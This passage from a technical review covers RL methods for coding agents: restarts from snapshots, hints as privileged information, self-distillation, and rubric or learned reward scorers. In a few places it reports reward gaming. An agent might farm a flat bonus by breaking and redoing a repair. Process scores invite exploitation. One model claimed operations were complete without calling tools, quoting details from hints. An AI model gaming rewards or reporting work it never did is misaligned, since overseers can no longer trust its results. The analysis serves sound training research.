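| Benchmark | Tasks | Before RL | Plain GRPO | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard | 51 | 62.7% | 74.5% | 84.3% |
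| DeepSWE benchmark | 113 | 37.2% | 33.6% | 40.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 49.4% | 39.3% | 64.0% |

These scores measure the trained model under each benchmark's official rules, unlike the search results. Restarts cut the time for a training step from 3.77 hours with plain GRPO to 2.28 hours, because six of the eight attempts reused earlier work.

Training with restarts beat plain GRPO by 24.7 points on Terminal-Bench and 7.1 points on the DeepSWE benchmark. Plain GRPO scored below the starting model on both, which accounts for 10.1 points of the first lead and half of the second. Because plain GRPO made the model worse on these benchmarks, it may have had unsuitable settings, so beating it is weaker evidence than beating a well-tuned run. Compared with the starting model, training with restarts gained 14.6 points on Terminal-Bench, 3.5 on the DeepSWE benchmark and 21.6 on the third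 benchmark.

The benchmarks are small, and the lead over GRPO is about 5 tasks on SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard, 8 on the DeepSWE benchmark and 22 on Terminal-Bench. The first two leads are only 1.2 and 1.1 standard errors by Miller's unpaired formula, and the third is 3.4. The 3.5-point gain over the starting model on the DeepSWE benchmark is about four tasks, which could easily be due to chance.

In this comparison, the new method also adds snapshots, test diagnostics, corrective turns and a different rule for advantages all at once, and the ablations measured their effects only on search. A training run with restarts but no corrective turns would show how much the guidance contributes. Comparing the method with a version of GRPO that uses hints after failures could also help, since both would then have access to the diagnostics.

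### Other uses of intermediate states

Three other methods start attempts partway through a task but don't use test diagnostics to repair a failure. *Agent-G²* (Wang, Miao et al., 2026) starts the agent partway through an expert's successful attempt. *Branching Policy Optimization* (He, Chen et al., 2026) branches an ordinary attempt where the policy is uncertain. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) forks the environment to measure how much a particular step contributed.

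| Method | Starting point of the extra attempts | How the method chooses it | Result compared with plain GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-G², Wang and colleagues | Partway through an expert's attempt | Random draw around a depth that adjusts to recent success rates | 95.3% against 72.8% on household tasks in text, 1.5-billion-parameter model |
| Branching Policy Optimization, He and colleagues | Partway through the agent's own attempt | Highest uncertainty about the next action | 29.8% against 24.0% on SWE-bench Verified, 7-billion-parameter model |
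| Counterfactual Rollout Replay, Li and colleagues | Partway through the agent's own attempt | Uncertainty and type of action | 41.7% against 36.7% on SWE-bench Verified with equal training time, 14-billion-parameter model |

Agent-G² starts the agent partway through an expert's attempt. If the expert took 20 actions, Agent-G² might carry out the first 12 and leave the rest to the agent. The agent fails every time if this start is too short and succeeds every time if it is too long, so Wang and colleagues aim for a success rate near 50%. When a batch falls below that, the next batch starts further along. The method also groups tasks by the length of the expert's attempt and gives longer starts to groups with lower success rates.

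The method then draws the depth for each task from a normal distribution, because several neighbouring depths are usually about equally informative. Always using the centre of the distribution instead lowered the score from 95.3% to 89.8%. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to covering a range of depths, but drawing evenly from a range scored 88.3%, slightly worse than using a fixed depth. The shape of the distribution may therefore matter more than they suggest.

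The agent also learns to imitate the expert's opening actions. With this training alone, the agent reached only 26.6%, so most of the benefit came from practice after the expert's actions ended.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on household tasks and online shopping, not on software. It needs one expert attempt per task, and a reference patch isn't enough because it contains only the final change, not the steps that led to it. A stronger model could supply attempts, but it is least likely to solve the hardest tasks, where help would be most useful.

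Branching Policy Optimization runs one full attempt, returns to its most uncertain steps and samples other continuations from each. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which is high when several next actions are about equally likely. Two equally likely actions give an entropy of 0.69, while actions with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 give 0.10. The method compares each continuation only with others from the same step. If one of four passes, the passing continuation gets an advantage of +1 and the others get −0.33.

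Comparing continuations from a shared state removes the effect of luck earlier in the attempt. Suppose half of all attempts reach a good state, from which 80% pass, and half reach a bad one, from which 20% pass. The variance of the reward is 0.25 over all attempts, but 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 among attempts from either state alone. The remaining 36% of the variance comes from differences between the two states. He and colleagues prove that the comparison removes exactly this part. In their runs on SWE-bench Verified, the share of training steps with a useful signal rose from 71% to 94%.

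Each snapshot took 1.9 seconds, compared with 182 seconds for an average attempt. However, the agent could make only 25 tool calls per attempt, so the results may not hold for longer tasks.

An agent's mistake can also be in a step where it was not uncertain. An agent that is confident the date parser is finished will submit without trying `Z`, and a search for uncertain steps may miss that mistake. When SPROUT used uncertainty to choose restart points for Qwen3.8-27B, the search solved 71.7% of the DeepSWE benchmark, the same as four fresh attempts and less than the 78.6% solved with diagnostics and corrective turns. On Terminal-Bench it solved 76.4%, ten percentage points more than fresh attempts, so restarting without guidance can help on some tasks.

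Counterfactual Rollout Replay measures what individual steps contributed to an attempt's result. It selects up to four steps in each attempt, favouring uncertain ones and those that edit files. At each selected step, it restores the environment, takes a different action and lets the agent finish. The step's advantage is the original reward minus the alternative one, so it is +1 if only the original attempt passed, −1 if only the alternative passed, and 0 if both had the same result. All other steps get the usual group advantage.

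Comparing an action with a single alternative gives a noisy estimate of its advantage. If the original action leads to a pass 60% of the time and the alternative 40% of the time, the advantage averages +0.2, but it is −1 in 16% of comparisons and 0 in 48%. The method also never trains on the alternative. If every original attempt fails and one alternative passes, the agent learns which action to avoid but doesn't learn from the successful attempt, whereas SPROUT would reinforce that attempt.

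Li and colleagues tested whether replacing failed attempts with better alternatives works better than using the alternatives only to score steps. With 48 processor-hours per method, replacement reached 34.4% on SWE-bench Verified, scoring reached 36.2%, and plain GRPO reached 33.3%. This favours scoring over replacement, but the alternatives came from ordinary sampling, without test diagnostics or a corrective turn.

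With the extra attempts, the full run took 321 processor-hours, compared with 188 for plain GRPO on the same number of original attempts. Giving GRPO the same training time raised its score only from 36.4% to 36.7%, so the extra computation doesn't explain the gain. In a smaller test with one run per setting, doubling the computation used for restoring and replaying lowered the method's score from 36.2% to 34.8%. Quadrupling it lowered the score to 33.2%, about the same as GRPO's 33.4%.

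## Training the agent to work without the hints

Hints, expert openings and corrective turns help the agent during training but are not available when it has to fix a new issue. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) calls this help privileged information, the common term for any signal available in training but not once the agent is deployed. An agent that succeeds with this information may learn the skill the task needs, or may only learn to use the information.

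Suppose a hint for the date parser names `parser.py`. The agent usually starts by searching the repository for `parse_date`, but with the hint it opens `parser.py` at once and writes that date parsing probably happens there. An instruction to reason as if no hint had been given, like the one in Agent-RLVR, could encourage such an explanation. If the patch passes the tests and training reinforces the attempt with the hint removed from the prompt, the agent learns to open a file on a guess and justify the guess afterwards, and in the next repository the guess will probably be wrong.

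Models do reuse hints this directly. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) gave models a list of a reference agent's actions on text-based household tasks, and 71–89% of the actions they took appeared word for word in the list. On customer requests, a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model that could see the reference agent's reasoning often confirmed that an operation was complete without calling any tool. Of 130 such attempts, 116 quoted an order number or price from the hint. The reward check can detect that an operation never happened, but not that a claim about a file was a lucky guess.

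### The importance weight

A hinted attempt y comes from the policy π(y | task, hint), but the policy to improve is π(y | task). The standard correction multiplies the update by an importance weight:

w = π(y | task) / π(y | task, hint).

If we treat "open `parser.py`" as a single token, and its probability as the first action is 0.9 with the hint and 0.01 without, its weight is 0.01 / 0.9, or about 0.011. In 100 hinted attempts, the token appears about 90 times, for a total weight of about 1. In 100 ordinary attempts, it appears about once, with a weight of 1. The exact correction therefore gives the same average update as ordinary attempts, but through many small changes instead of one rare large one.

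If training ignores the mismatch, each of the 90 appearances has a weight of 1. The total push towards a token to which the policy gives a very low probability is then 90 times as strong.

The correction can also make the update noisy. In the other 10 hinted attempts, the agent does something else, and those actions have an average weight of 0.99 / 0.1 = 9.9, so a few attempts that ignored the hint can dominate the update.

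The exact weight of a whole attempt is the product of its tokens' weights. Three tokens like the one above would reduce it to about one in a million, so the attempt would have almost no effect on training. Training methods usually weight each token separately instead. This is an approximation, because a token late in the attempt can have a weight near 1 even if the agent would rarely have got that far without the hints. In the date parser example, the approximation helps. The agent learns almost nothing about guessing the file, which it can still find by searching, but it learns a good deal about repairing the offset code once the file is open.

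However, the weight can suppress good habits as well as bad guesses. If the hint were "run every string in the issue before submitting", it might also raise the probability of that check's first token from 0.01 to 0.9. The correction would then suppress a check that the agent should learn to run.

### Compromises between the two weights

Nath and colleagues applied the correction token by token to mathematics problems. Training was unstable when they calculated the weights as if the hinted attempts had come from the unhinted policy. With the correct weights, it still diverged after about 50 steps until they removed GRPO's usual limits on the weights. They blame the limits for inflating small weights. The limits may also have contributed in another way. Under the standard formula, when a token's weight is below the lower limit, a failed attempt no longer makes that token less likely, but a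 successful attempt still makes it more likely.

They also multiply each weight w by 1/(P + w), where P is the 90th percentile of the weights in the attempt. This makes unlikely tokens count for more relative to others and stops very large weights from dominating. The gains were modest in preliminary tests.

*ADHint* (2025) copies the opening of a teacher's solution into the attempt. For the copied tokens, it sets the sampling probability in the weight to 1, so the weight equals the probability under the unhinted policy.

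*Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza, Vattikonda et al., 2026) combines the exact weight with a penalty for the distance between the hinted and unhinted policies. For the unhinted policy, this penalty has the same effect as imitating hinted attempts with a fixed weight β. If β is 0.25 and the reward is 1, the token in the example gets a weight of 0.011 + 0.25 ≈ 0.26. The imitation also applies to failed attempts.

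The table compares that token with an ordinary one whose probability is 0.5 with or without the hint. It assumes a reward of 1 and, for Nath and colleagues' method, a P of 1.

| Method | Weight of the unlikely token | Weight of the ordinary token | First as a share of second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact correction | 0.011 | 1 | 1% |
| Nath and colleagues, with the extra factor | 0.011 | 0.5 | 2% |
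| *ADHint*, if both tokens are copied | 0.01 | 0.5 | 2% |
| Penaloza and colleagues, β = 0.25 | 0.26 | 1.25 | 21% |
| No correction | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Nath and colleagues' method averaged 51.0% on seven mathematics benchmarks with a 7-billion-parameter model, while plain GRPO averaged 49.3%. With longer answers, the method's lead was 0.3 points for the same model and 3.4 points for a 32-billion-parameter model.

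Their theory suggests why the gains are small. With exact weights, and assuming that hinted attempts have the same average advantage on every task, the extra improvement from hints on a task is proportional to p(1 − p)^k, where p is the success rate without a hint and k is the number of attempts that must all fail before the hint appears. With k = 8, the extra improvement is largest at a success rate of about 11%. It falls to about a fifth of that at a 1% success rate and about a fortieth at 0.1%. Hints with exact weights therefore help little on very hard tasks, so a method aimed at those tasks has to accept some bias.

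Penaloza and colleagues got larger gains on travel planning and customer service tasks. They use a single model as both teacher and student. Only the teacher sees privileged information, and training can update either role or both. The information came from successful attempts by a 671-billion-parameter model. With an 8-billion-parameter student, plain RL scored 27.5% on travel planning and 23.9% on customer service, while the three versions of the method scored 41–44% and 30–31%. Plain RL had no access to the larger model's successful attempts, so a fairer baseline is to fine-tune on those attempts, including their reasoning, before RL. That baseline scored 32.3% and 29.1%, so the method has a clear lead on travel planning and a small one on customer service.

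The scores generally fell as the initial gap between the hinted and unhinted policies grew. On the customer service tasks, when training updated only the student, hints that listed only tool names worked better than hints that also gave the tools' arguments. By analogy, a coding hint that names a kind of check may transfer better than one that gives the edit, but the experiments did not include code repair.

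### Using part of a solution to reach good states

Keeping the hint in the agent's input during the update removes the mismatch, because training then changes the same policy that produced the attempt. But the policy is trained only with hints, so the improvement has to carry over to tasks without them.

*POPE* (privileged on-policy exploration; Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) relies on this carry-over for mathematics problems that the model almost never solves. For each problem, it tests several opening portions of a human solution and picks the shortest that lets the model succeed at least once. Only half of the training problems include this portion. The model trains only to continue from the human text, not to reproduce it.

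Qu and colleagues explain the transfer as stitching. With the partial solution, the model reaches states from which it sometimes succeeds, and RL makes it better at finishing from there. On the same problem without the partial solution, the model then only has to reach one of these states instead of discovering a whole solution. In the date parser example, an agent that has practised the repair with `parser.py` open only has to find the file.

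| Training | Hard training problems, one attempt | Hard training problems, at least one of 16 attempts | HMMT 2025 contest problems, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 29.1% |
| RL without partial solutions | 13.6% | 32.9% | 31.0% |
| POPE | 15.5% | 42.5% | 37.8% |
| Fine-tuning on partial solutions and the model's successful continuations | 5.1% | 24.5% | 30.1% |
| Fine-tuning on full human solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 24.5% |

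All the scores are for problems attempted without help. The large lead with 16 attempts fits the idea that guidance adds solutions the model wouldn't otherwise find. Both fine-tuning runs did worse than RL without guidance, so copying solutions the model was unlikely to produce worked less well than practising from them. Da and colleagues also got a worse agent when they fine-tuned on hinted attempts.

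Guidance also mattered more when the training set included easy problems. After Qu and colleagues added about 1,000 of them, the model trained with ordinary RL solved only 2.2% of the hard problems in one attempt, while the model trained with POPE solved 14.0%. They attribute the drop under ordinary RL to interference, in which RL keeps improving the model on problems that already earn rewards at the expense of the others. The same interference could affect repository training, where developers often mix tasks of different difficulty.

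The most useful experiment changed only the instruction. Normally, the model is told to study the partial solution and identify the steps it contains before continuing. In the changed version, it is told to use the partial solution without repeating or paraphrasing any of it. This change made the model succeed more often with help but less often without it. When the model revisits the given steps, it practises reasoning that it could also produce alone, and the changed instruction removes that practice. A coding agent should therefore work out why the hint is right, for example by running the search that leads to `parser.py`, even though this makes the hinted attempt longer.

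Like Agent-G², this method needs more than a reference patch, so it doesn't transfer directly to repositories. SPROUT's restarts with corrective turns are a closer match for that setting.

### Learning from feedback in hindsight

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, avoid hinted attempts altogether. Distillation means training a student model to match a teacher's probabilities. In this method, called SDPO, the student and the teacher are the same model, but only the teacher sees the feedback:

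1. The student makes an ordinary attempt, and the system collects feedback such as an error message. If another attempt at the same problem passed, the system can add it as a sample solution.
2. The teacher reads the task and the feedback, then calculates how probable each token of the existing attempt would be. It doesn't write a new attempt.
3. The advantage of a token is the logarithm of its probability under the teacher divided by its probability under the student.

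Suppose the student fixed `+02:00` and then submitted, an action to which it gave a probability of 0.6. After reading about the crash on `Z`, the teacher gives submission a probability of 0.1, so its advantage is log(0.1 / 0.6) = −1.79. The probability of running the `Z` string rises from 0.05 to 0.5, so that action gets an advantage of +2.30, even though the student never took it. The method calculates these advantages for the 100 most likely tokens at each position, so the student can learn from one failed attempt both where the mistake was and what to do instead. This works even when every attempt in a group fails.

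The attempts come from the unhinted policy, so they need no correction for hints. The update still increases the probability of unlikely tokens only modestly. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.01 and the teacher gives it 0.9, its advantage is 4.5, but in the basic form of the loss the update multiplies this by the student's probability, giving 0.045 per attempt. On the same scale, a passing token gets 0.01 with exact importance weights and 0.9 with no correction.

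Hübotter and colleagues tested the method on 131 contest problems from LiveCodeBench, which call for short programs. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and matched GRPO's final score with a quarter of the attempts. They seem to have used the same problems for training and validation, keeping half of the tests for validation, so the results show faster learning on those problems more than they show general skill.

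After 60 steps, the student scored 39.9% when the teacher was given only the test output, 42.6% when it was given only a successful attempt, and 48.3% when it was given both. A hard task with no successful attempts can provide only test output, so the gain there may be much smaller than the headline result. The method also needs a model that can interpret feedback. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it did worse than GRPO. The teacher also needs to change slowly, since training eventually diverged when it always used the student's latest weights.

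SDPO trains the model towards the predictions it makes as a teacher, after reading the feedback, whereas with hints and restarts the test results determine the update. Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that this signal is biased relative to the reward. If the feedback shows the failing input, the teacher might assign a higher probability to code that handles only that input, and training would reinforce that code before any test had run on it. Adding the GRPO advantage gives the test results some influence over the update. This helped the smallest model and slightly hurt the 8-billion-parameter one.

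### What the teacher may know

A student can't fully match a teacher that knows something the student has no way to find out. Suppose ten tasks look alike at the start, and the hint names a different file in each. The best the student can do is give each file a probability of 10%. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) cites a study that attributes failures in mathematics to this kind of averaging. According to *DemoPSD* (2026), the student may also start to memorize which answer belongs to which task after making fast early progress.

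*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, proposes that privileged information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it sees in use, and harmful if the student has to presuppose or memorize it. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) similarly reports that self-distillation worked when the privileged information was a rule shared across tasks and failed when it was specific to one task, such as the answer to a problem.

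Whether a detail is safe can change during an agent's attempt. The name `parser.py` is unsafe until search results show it, because nothing the agent has seen before then supports it. A value that appears only in a hidden test is never safe. *SWE-Ladder* (2026), which applies self-distillation to software repair, accounts for this by ordering the evidence the teacher sees across the stages of training, as the agent learns to locate, reproduce and patch a bug.

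The evidence for the rule is mixed, though. Penaloza and colleagues also tested a version in which the student makes the attempts and the teacher's probabilities supplement the reward. In that version, the most detailed information, which included tool names and arguments specific to each task, usually worked best, except when it made the teacher's probabilities too different from the student's. The reward may have limited the harm from task-specific details by tying the update to real success.

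Self-distillation can also remove useful hesitation. Hübotter and colleagues found that their models' answers became much shorter, by up to 11 times on chemistry questions, and present this as more efficient reasoning. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* cites work that traces later failures to models no longer expressing uncertainty, because the teacher they learned from had been given the answer. A coding agent needs some uncertainty so that it tries `Z` before submitting the date parser.

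### When to give and withdraw hints

Giving a hint only after every ordinary attempt has failed is the simplest way to fade hints, since it needs no schedule. Nath and colleagues compared this rule with two others, with these average scores on the mathematics benchmarks:

| When the model gets a hint | Score without hints |
|---|---|
| Never (plain GRPO) | 49.3% |
| When every attempt fails | 51.0% |
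| When fewer than 25% of attempts pass | 50.5% |
| Always | 41.0% |

The results for the first two hint rules are too close to tell which is better. With constant hints, the model scored more than eight points lower than with no hints, and only 2.5 points higher than before training.

A developer can also shorten the hint. *ADHint* makes the copied opening longer or shorter depending on how hard the problem was in unhinted attempts. For the date parser, the hint could shrink from a plan and a location to the plan alone, then to nothing. Qu and colleagues kept the length fixed, and the training still carried over to unhinted problems, which they credit to the model's habit of going back over earlier steps. Varying the hint length may therefore matter less for models that already check their work.

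Whatever the rule, some attempts should always run without hints, because hinted success alone is misleading. If hinted success rises from 30% to 80% while unhinted success stays at 2%, the agent has learned to follow hints. A shrinking gap between the two doesn't prove that the agent has learned to work without hints either. In one of Penaloza and colleagues' settings, the hinted and unhinted policies became nearly identical early in training because the model had learned to ignore the hints, and it ended up performing worse than plain RL. The level of unhinted success is a better measure, preferably on tasks outside the training set, since an agent can also improve on the training tasks by memorizing which file belongs to which task.

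For repository work, SPROUT and the method of Liufu and colleagues both include such attempts by design. Liufu and colleagues found that using feedback instead of fresh second attempts raised first-attempt success by 1.3 points. This is direct evidence of transfer on real code, but the gain is much smaller than the best results from travel planning and short programs.

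## Adding scores for the process to the test result

Even with hints and restarts, all eight attempts in a group can still fail, leaving the agent nothing to learn from. A process score can rank attempts that all failed or all passed, but it also gives the agent a second target to exploit.

### When extra rewards are harmless

Researchers studied this trade-off long before language models. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes a simulated cyclist that was rewarded for moving towards its goal but not penalised for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles. The paper proves that one kind of extra reward, potential-based shaping, can't cause this.

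A potential Φ gives each state a number for how promising it is. A step from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

F(s, s′) = Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

The general formula multiplies Φ(s′) by a discount factor, which is 1 here. Over a whole attempt, the potential of every intermediate state is added once and subtracted once, leaving only Φ(end) − Φ(start). If the potential of every final state is zero, the added rewards total −Φ(start) whatever the agent did. The expected reward of every policy shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

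For the date parser, Φ might be 0 at the start, 0.3 once the agent has found the right line, 0.6 once `+02:00` works, and 0 after submission. Finding the line earns 0.3, the repair earns another 0.3, and submitting subtracts 0.6. An agent that breaks the repair and redoes it loses 0.3 and then regains it. If each repair instead earned a flat bonus of 0.3, the agent could raise its score by repeatedly breaking and redoing the repair.

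Ng and colleagues also proved that any extra reward without this form will, in at least one environment, make a worse policy score highest.

Potential-based rewards, which the guarantee covers, add the same total to every attempt at a task, so they cancel out when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. They can help only a method that credits individual steps, such as one with a critic. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover any score that changes the ranking of whole attempts from the same starting point.

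Most rubric scores are added to the reward once, at the end, and never subtracted again. Suppose the reward is the test result plus 0.3 times the rubric score. A policy that passes 60% of the time with an average score of 0.4 has an average reward of 0.72. One that passes 50% of the time with an average score of 0.9 has an average reward of 0.77, so training would favor the policy that solves fewer tasks.

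### Similarity to the reference patch

SWE-RL, Meta's early training run, used no tests. Masud and colleagues classify its reward as rule-based similarity. A malformed answer received −1, and any other answer received a score between 0 and 1 based on how much of its text matched the reference patch. If each patch has 400 characters and 380 match, the similarity is 2 × 380 / 800 = 0.95.

This reward is rarely sparse, because even a wrong patch usually shares some text with the right one. But it measures resemblance, so a patch for the date parser that copies the reference except for the minus sign could score above 0.95 and still read New York's offset as five hours ahead. Masud and colleagues describe the same weakness in PairCode and SecRepair, two systems for repairing security flaws. PPO-Coder, which writes short programs, combines test results with similarity to the reference program's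 structure and data flow.

### A rubric for each issue

A rubric can reward progress without requiring the agent to reproduce one particular patch. *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to write a separate rubric for each issue. Each rubric covers where the agent should look, what kind of edit it should make, whether it works in an orderly way, and whether it stays within a reasonable number of steps. The score is a weighted sum of how well the attempt meets each criterion.

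An invented rubric for the date parser shows how this works on two failed attempts:

| Criterion | Weight | Fixed only `+02:00` | Never found the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes `parse_date` in `parser.py` | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Keeps the offset in every form the issue shows | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Does not repeat checks without editing in between | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Finishes within 30 turns | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
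| Score | | 0.85 | 0.20 |

The rubric also carries some of the bias of the similarity reward. A correct fix in another file could lose the first 0.4.

Han and colleagues first used MiniMax 2.5, an open model, to write rubrics, then fine-tuned a generator on them. They trained the scorer on pairs of attempts. In some pairs one attempt passed the tests and the other failed. In others both were plausible and MiniMax 2.5 preferred one under the rubric. For a preferred attempt with score s⁺ and another with score s⁻, the loss is

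L = −log σ(s⁺ − s⁻).

As in DPO, the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 0.8 and 0.6 give the same loss as 0.4 and 0.2. The scorer learns which attempt is better, but a score of 0.8 has no fixed meaning. This isn't a problem for GRPO, because adding a constant to every score in a group doesn't change the advantages.

In *SWE-TRACE*, the scorer reads the finished attempt and returns one number, although the abstract describes dense feedback on intermediate steps. All turns of an attempt still share one advantage, so the score helps when every attempt fails but does little to identify the turn that went wrong.

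### The margin between passes and failures

The combined reward has two cases, with s as the score and γ as a constant between 0.5 and 1:

- a failed attempt earns (1 − γ)s
- a passing attempt earns γ + (1 − γ)s

Han and colleagues give only a range for γ. If γ is 0.7, failed attempts get a reward between 0 and 0.3, and passing attempts get one between 0.7 and 1, so every pass gets at least 0.4 more than any failure. The failed attempt with a score of 0.85 gets 0.255, while a passing attempt with a score of 0.2 gets 0.76.

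Both cases follow one formula, γ times the test result plus (1 − γ) times the score. This is a weighted average in which the tests have more than half the weight. It always ranks a passing attempt above a failing one, but it can rank a policy that passes less often above one that passes more often. With γ = 0.7, a policy that passes 60% of the time with an average score of 0.6 earns 0.60, while one that passes 50% of the time with an average score of 0.9 earns 0.62.

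GRPO weakens the margin further when it normalises rewards by dividing by the group's standard deviation. For example, four failures with scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 receive rewards of 0.03, 0.06, 0.09 and 0.12, which have a mean of 0.075 and a standard deviation of 0.0335. The table compares this group with one that has the same scores but in which the last attempt passes.

| Group | Advantages, in order of score |
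|---|---|
| All four fail | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |
| The last attempt passes | −0.67, −0.58, −0.49, +1.73 |

The test result mostly determines the advantages in the mixed group, while the scorer alone determines them in the all-failed group. Raising γ to 0.99 would shrink the rewards to a thirtieth of their size but leave the advantages practically unchanged. The best of the four failures gets an advantage of +1.34, more than the +1 that a success gets under test results alone when two of four attempts pass.

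The size of the score differences doesn't matter either. Scores of 0.81, 0.82, 0.83 and 0.84 would produce nearly the same advantages, even though differences that small are probably noise. This also happens when all four attempts pass, so a correct patch can get an advantage of −1.34 for scoring slightly lower than the others.

Skipping the division, as Together AI did for DeepSWE-Preview, would restore the margin. The best failure would then get +0.045, and the pass in the mixed group would get +0.57. Han and colleagues kept the division and did not test skipping it. A strong update may be justified if the scorer ranks failures well, but the margin alone does not protect against a scorer that ranks them badly.

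### Results with the rubric score

Han and colleagues trained models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters and tested them on SWE-bench Verified. Both RL runs for each model started from the version of that model shown in the second row of this table.

| Training | 4B model | 30B model |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on ordinary successful attempts | 33.6% | 56.4% |
| Fine-tuning on shortened attempts | 37.8% | 59.2% |
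| RL on test results alone | 36.2% | 61.1% |
| RL with the rubric score added | 38.9% | 63.5% |
| The same model, with the scorer choosing actions during the test | 40.7% | 71.2% |

Adding the rubric score to the reward beat using test results alone by 2.7 points on the smaller model and 2.4 on the larger one. Each lead is less than one standard error by Miller's unpaired formula, though seeing a lead on both models makes the evidence slightly stronger. On the smaller model, RL on test results alone ended 1.6 points below the fine-tuned model it started from, so the full reward gained only 1.1 points over fine-tuning. On the larger model, it gained 4.3.

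The agents trained with the rubric also used about 10% fewer tokens per issue. This is less surprising, since the rubric directly rewards short, orderly attempts, but it shows that training on the criteria affected how the agents worked.

Process scores had a larger effect on the smaller model when Han and colleagues used them to prepare the fine-tuning data. At each step, a stronger model proposed several actions, such as inspecting a file, editing it or running a test. A checker with access to the tests and the location of the bug chose one. It gave higher scores to actions that improved the test results or moved towards the right function, and lower scores to repetition and long outputs. Fine-tuning on the resulting examples raised the agents' scores by 4.2 and 2.8 points and cut their token use by 22% and 29%. The checker could safely use hidden information because the agent was never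 trained to maximize the checker's scores.

The last row of the table shows the result of using the trained scorer on partial attempts. The agent proposes several next actions and carries out the one with the best score. On the larger model, this added 7.7 points and took 36.5 minutes per issue, whereas running several complete attempts in parallel reached 69.9% in 63.8 minutes. Han and colleagues state that the rubric generator doesn't know the answer, but their formula lists the test suite among the generator's inputs. If that suite includes the held-back tests, the result would not apply to a new issue without such tests.

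### A model that predicts the test result

A scorer can also judge the outcome without running any tests. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to read a complete attempt and its patch and answer "yes" or "no" to whether the agent resolved the issue. The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

Shum and colleagues trained the scorer on about 100,000 attempts labeled with test results. Errors in the tests therefore carry over to the scorer, though they removed tasks that no attempt had solved, many of which probably had faulty tests. The scorer also needs a long context. In one comparison, it could process only 12.5% of the attempts with a 32,000-token context, but all of them with 256,000 tokens.

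Researchers usually evaluate such a scorer by letting it choose the best of several attempts, but this turned out to be a poor guide to how well it works as a reward in RL. Two early scorers improved selection by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points. When Shum and colleagues used each as a reward, one led to steady improvement and the other made training collapse.

The two scorers differed on two other measures:

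- **Ranking accuracy (AUC)** is the chance that a passing attempt scores higher than a failing one. It was 0.764 for the scorer that worked and 0.669 for the one that didn't.
- **Calibration error (ECE)** is the average gap between the scores and the share of attempts that pass. If 60% of the attempts with scores near 0.9 pass, the gap for that range is 0.3. The errors were 0.077 and 0.210.

Selection depends only on which attempt scores highest, while RL uses every score. Suppose two passing attempts at the date parser score 0.9 and 0.2, and two failing attempts score 0.6 and 0.5. Selection picks the 0.9 attempt, which is correct. In RL, each attempt's advantage before normalisation is its score minus the mean, which is 0.55. The passing attempt that scored 0.2 gets −0.35 and the failing attempt that scored 0.6 gets +0.05, so training would discourage a correct solution and slightly encourage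 a wrong one.

Shum and colleagues also argue mathematically that a perfectly calibrated scorer gives the same average update as the true results, but this claim is too strong. If an agent passes 30% of the time and the scorer gives every attempt 0.3, the scores are perfectly calibrated, but the agent learns nothing from them. A scorer that adds 0.2 to every correct value is badly calibrated, but the error doesn't affect the update because the constant cancels within a group.

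The ranking measure has a related weakness, because it pools attempts at all 500 benchmark tasks. If an agent passes half of the tasks 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, a scorer that recognises only the type of task, and gives every attempt 0.8 or 0.2, has an AUC of 0.80 and no calibration error. Its AUC is higher and its calibration error lower than those of the scorer that worked. But it gives all attempts at the same task the same score, so every advantage in every group would be zero. For group-based RL, a developer should measure ranking accuracy separately within each task.

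Comparing the two scorers doesn't show which property matters more, because their training data also differed. The successful one was trained on attempts by several models on several task collections, with twice as many passes as failures. The other was trained only on Claude's attempts on one collection, with four times as many failures as passes. It may have done worse only because its training data was less similar to the attempts of the model being trained.

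### Combining predictions with real tests

For RL, Shum and colleagues added the score, s, to the test result. The reward was 1 + s for a pass, s for a failure, and s − 0.5 for an attempt that never finished. Apart from the penalty for unfinished attempts, this gives the tests and the score equal weight, so a failed patch with a perfect score would get the same reward as a passing patch with a score of zero.

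After 100 training steps, this reward reached 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for test results alone. The three-point lead is about one standard error by Miller's unpaired formula. The agents' results on four other benchmarks point the same way:

| Benchmark | Test results | Score | Both | Score from a poorly calibrated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Live (Lite) | 20.0% | 20.4% | 22.4% | 12.0% |
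| SWE-bench Multilingual | 33.3% | 33.0% | 35.7% | 21.0% |
| Multi-SWE-bench Mini | 18.5% | 18.8% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Terminal-Bench | 30.0% | 31.3% | 32.5% | 15.0% |

The model trained with the combined reward scored highest on all five benchmarks, 1.5 to 3 points above the model trained on test results alone. This consistency makes it less likely that the difference between these two models is due to chance, but another pair of training runs could still give a different result.

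Training on the good score alone worked about as well as training on tests on these four benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent improved faster at first than with tests, then fell behind. This is consistent with a scorer that gives useful credit for partial progress but makes mistakes that matter more as the agent improves. A poor scorer lowered performance by 8 to 15 points compared with tests alone, much more than a good scorer raised it.

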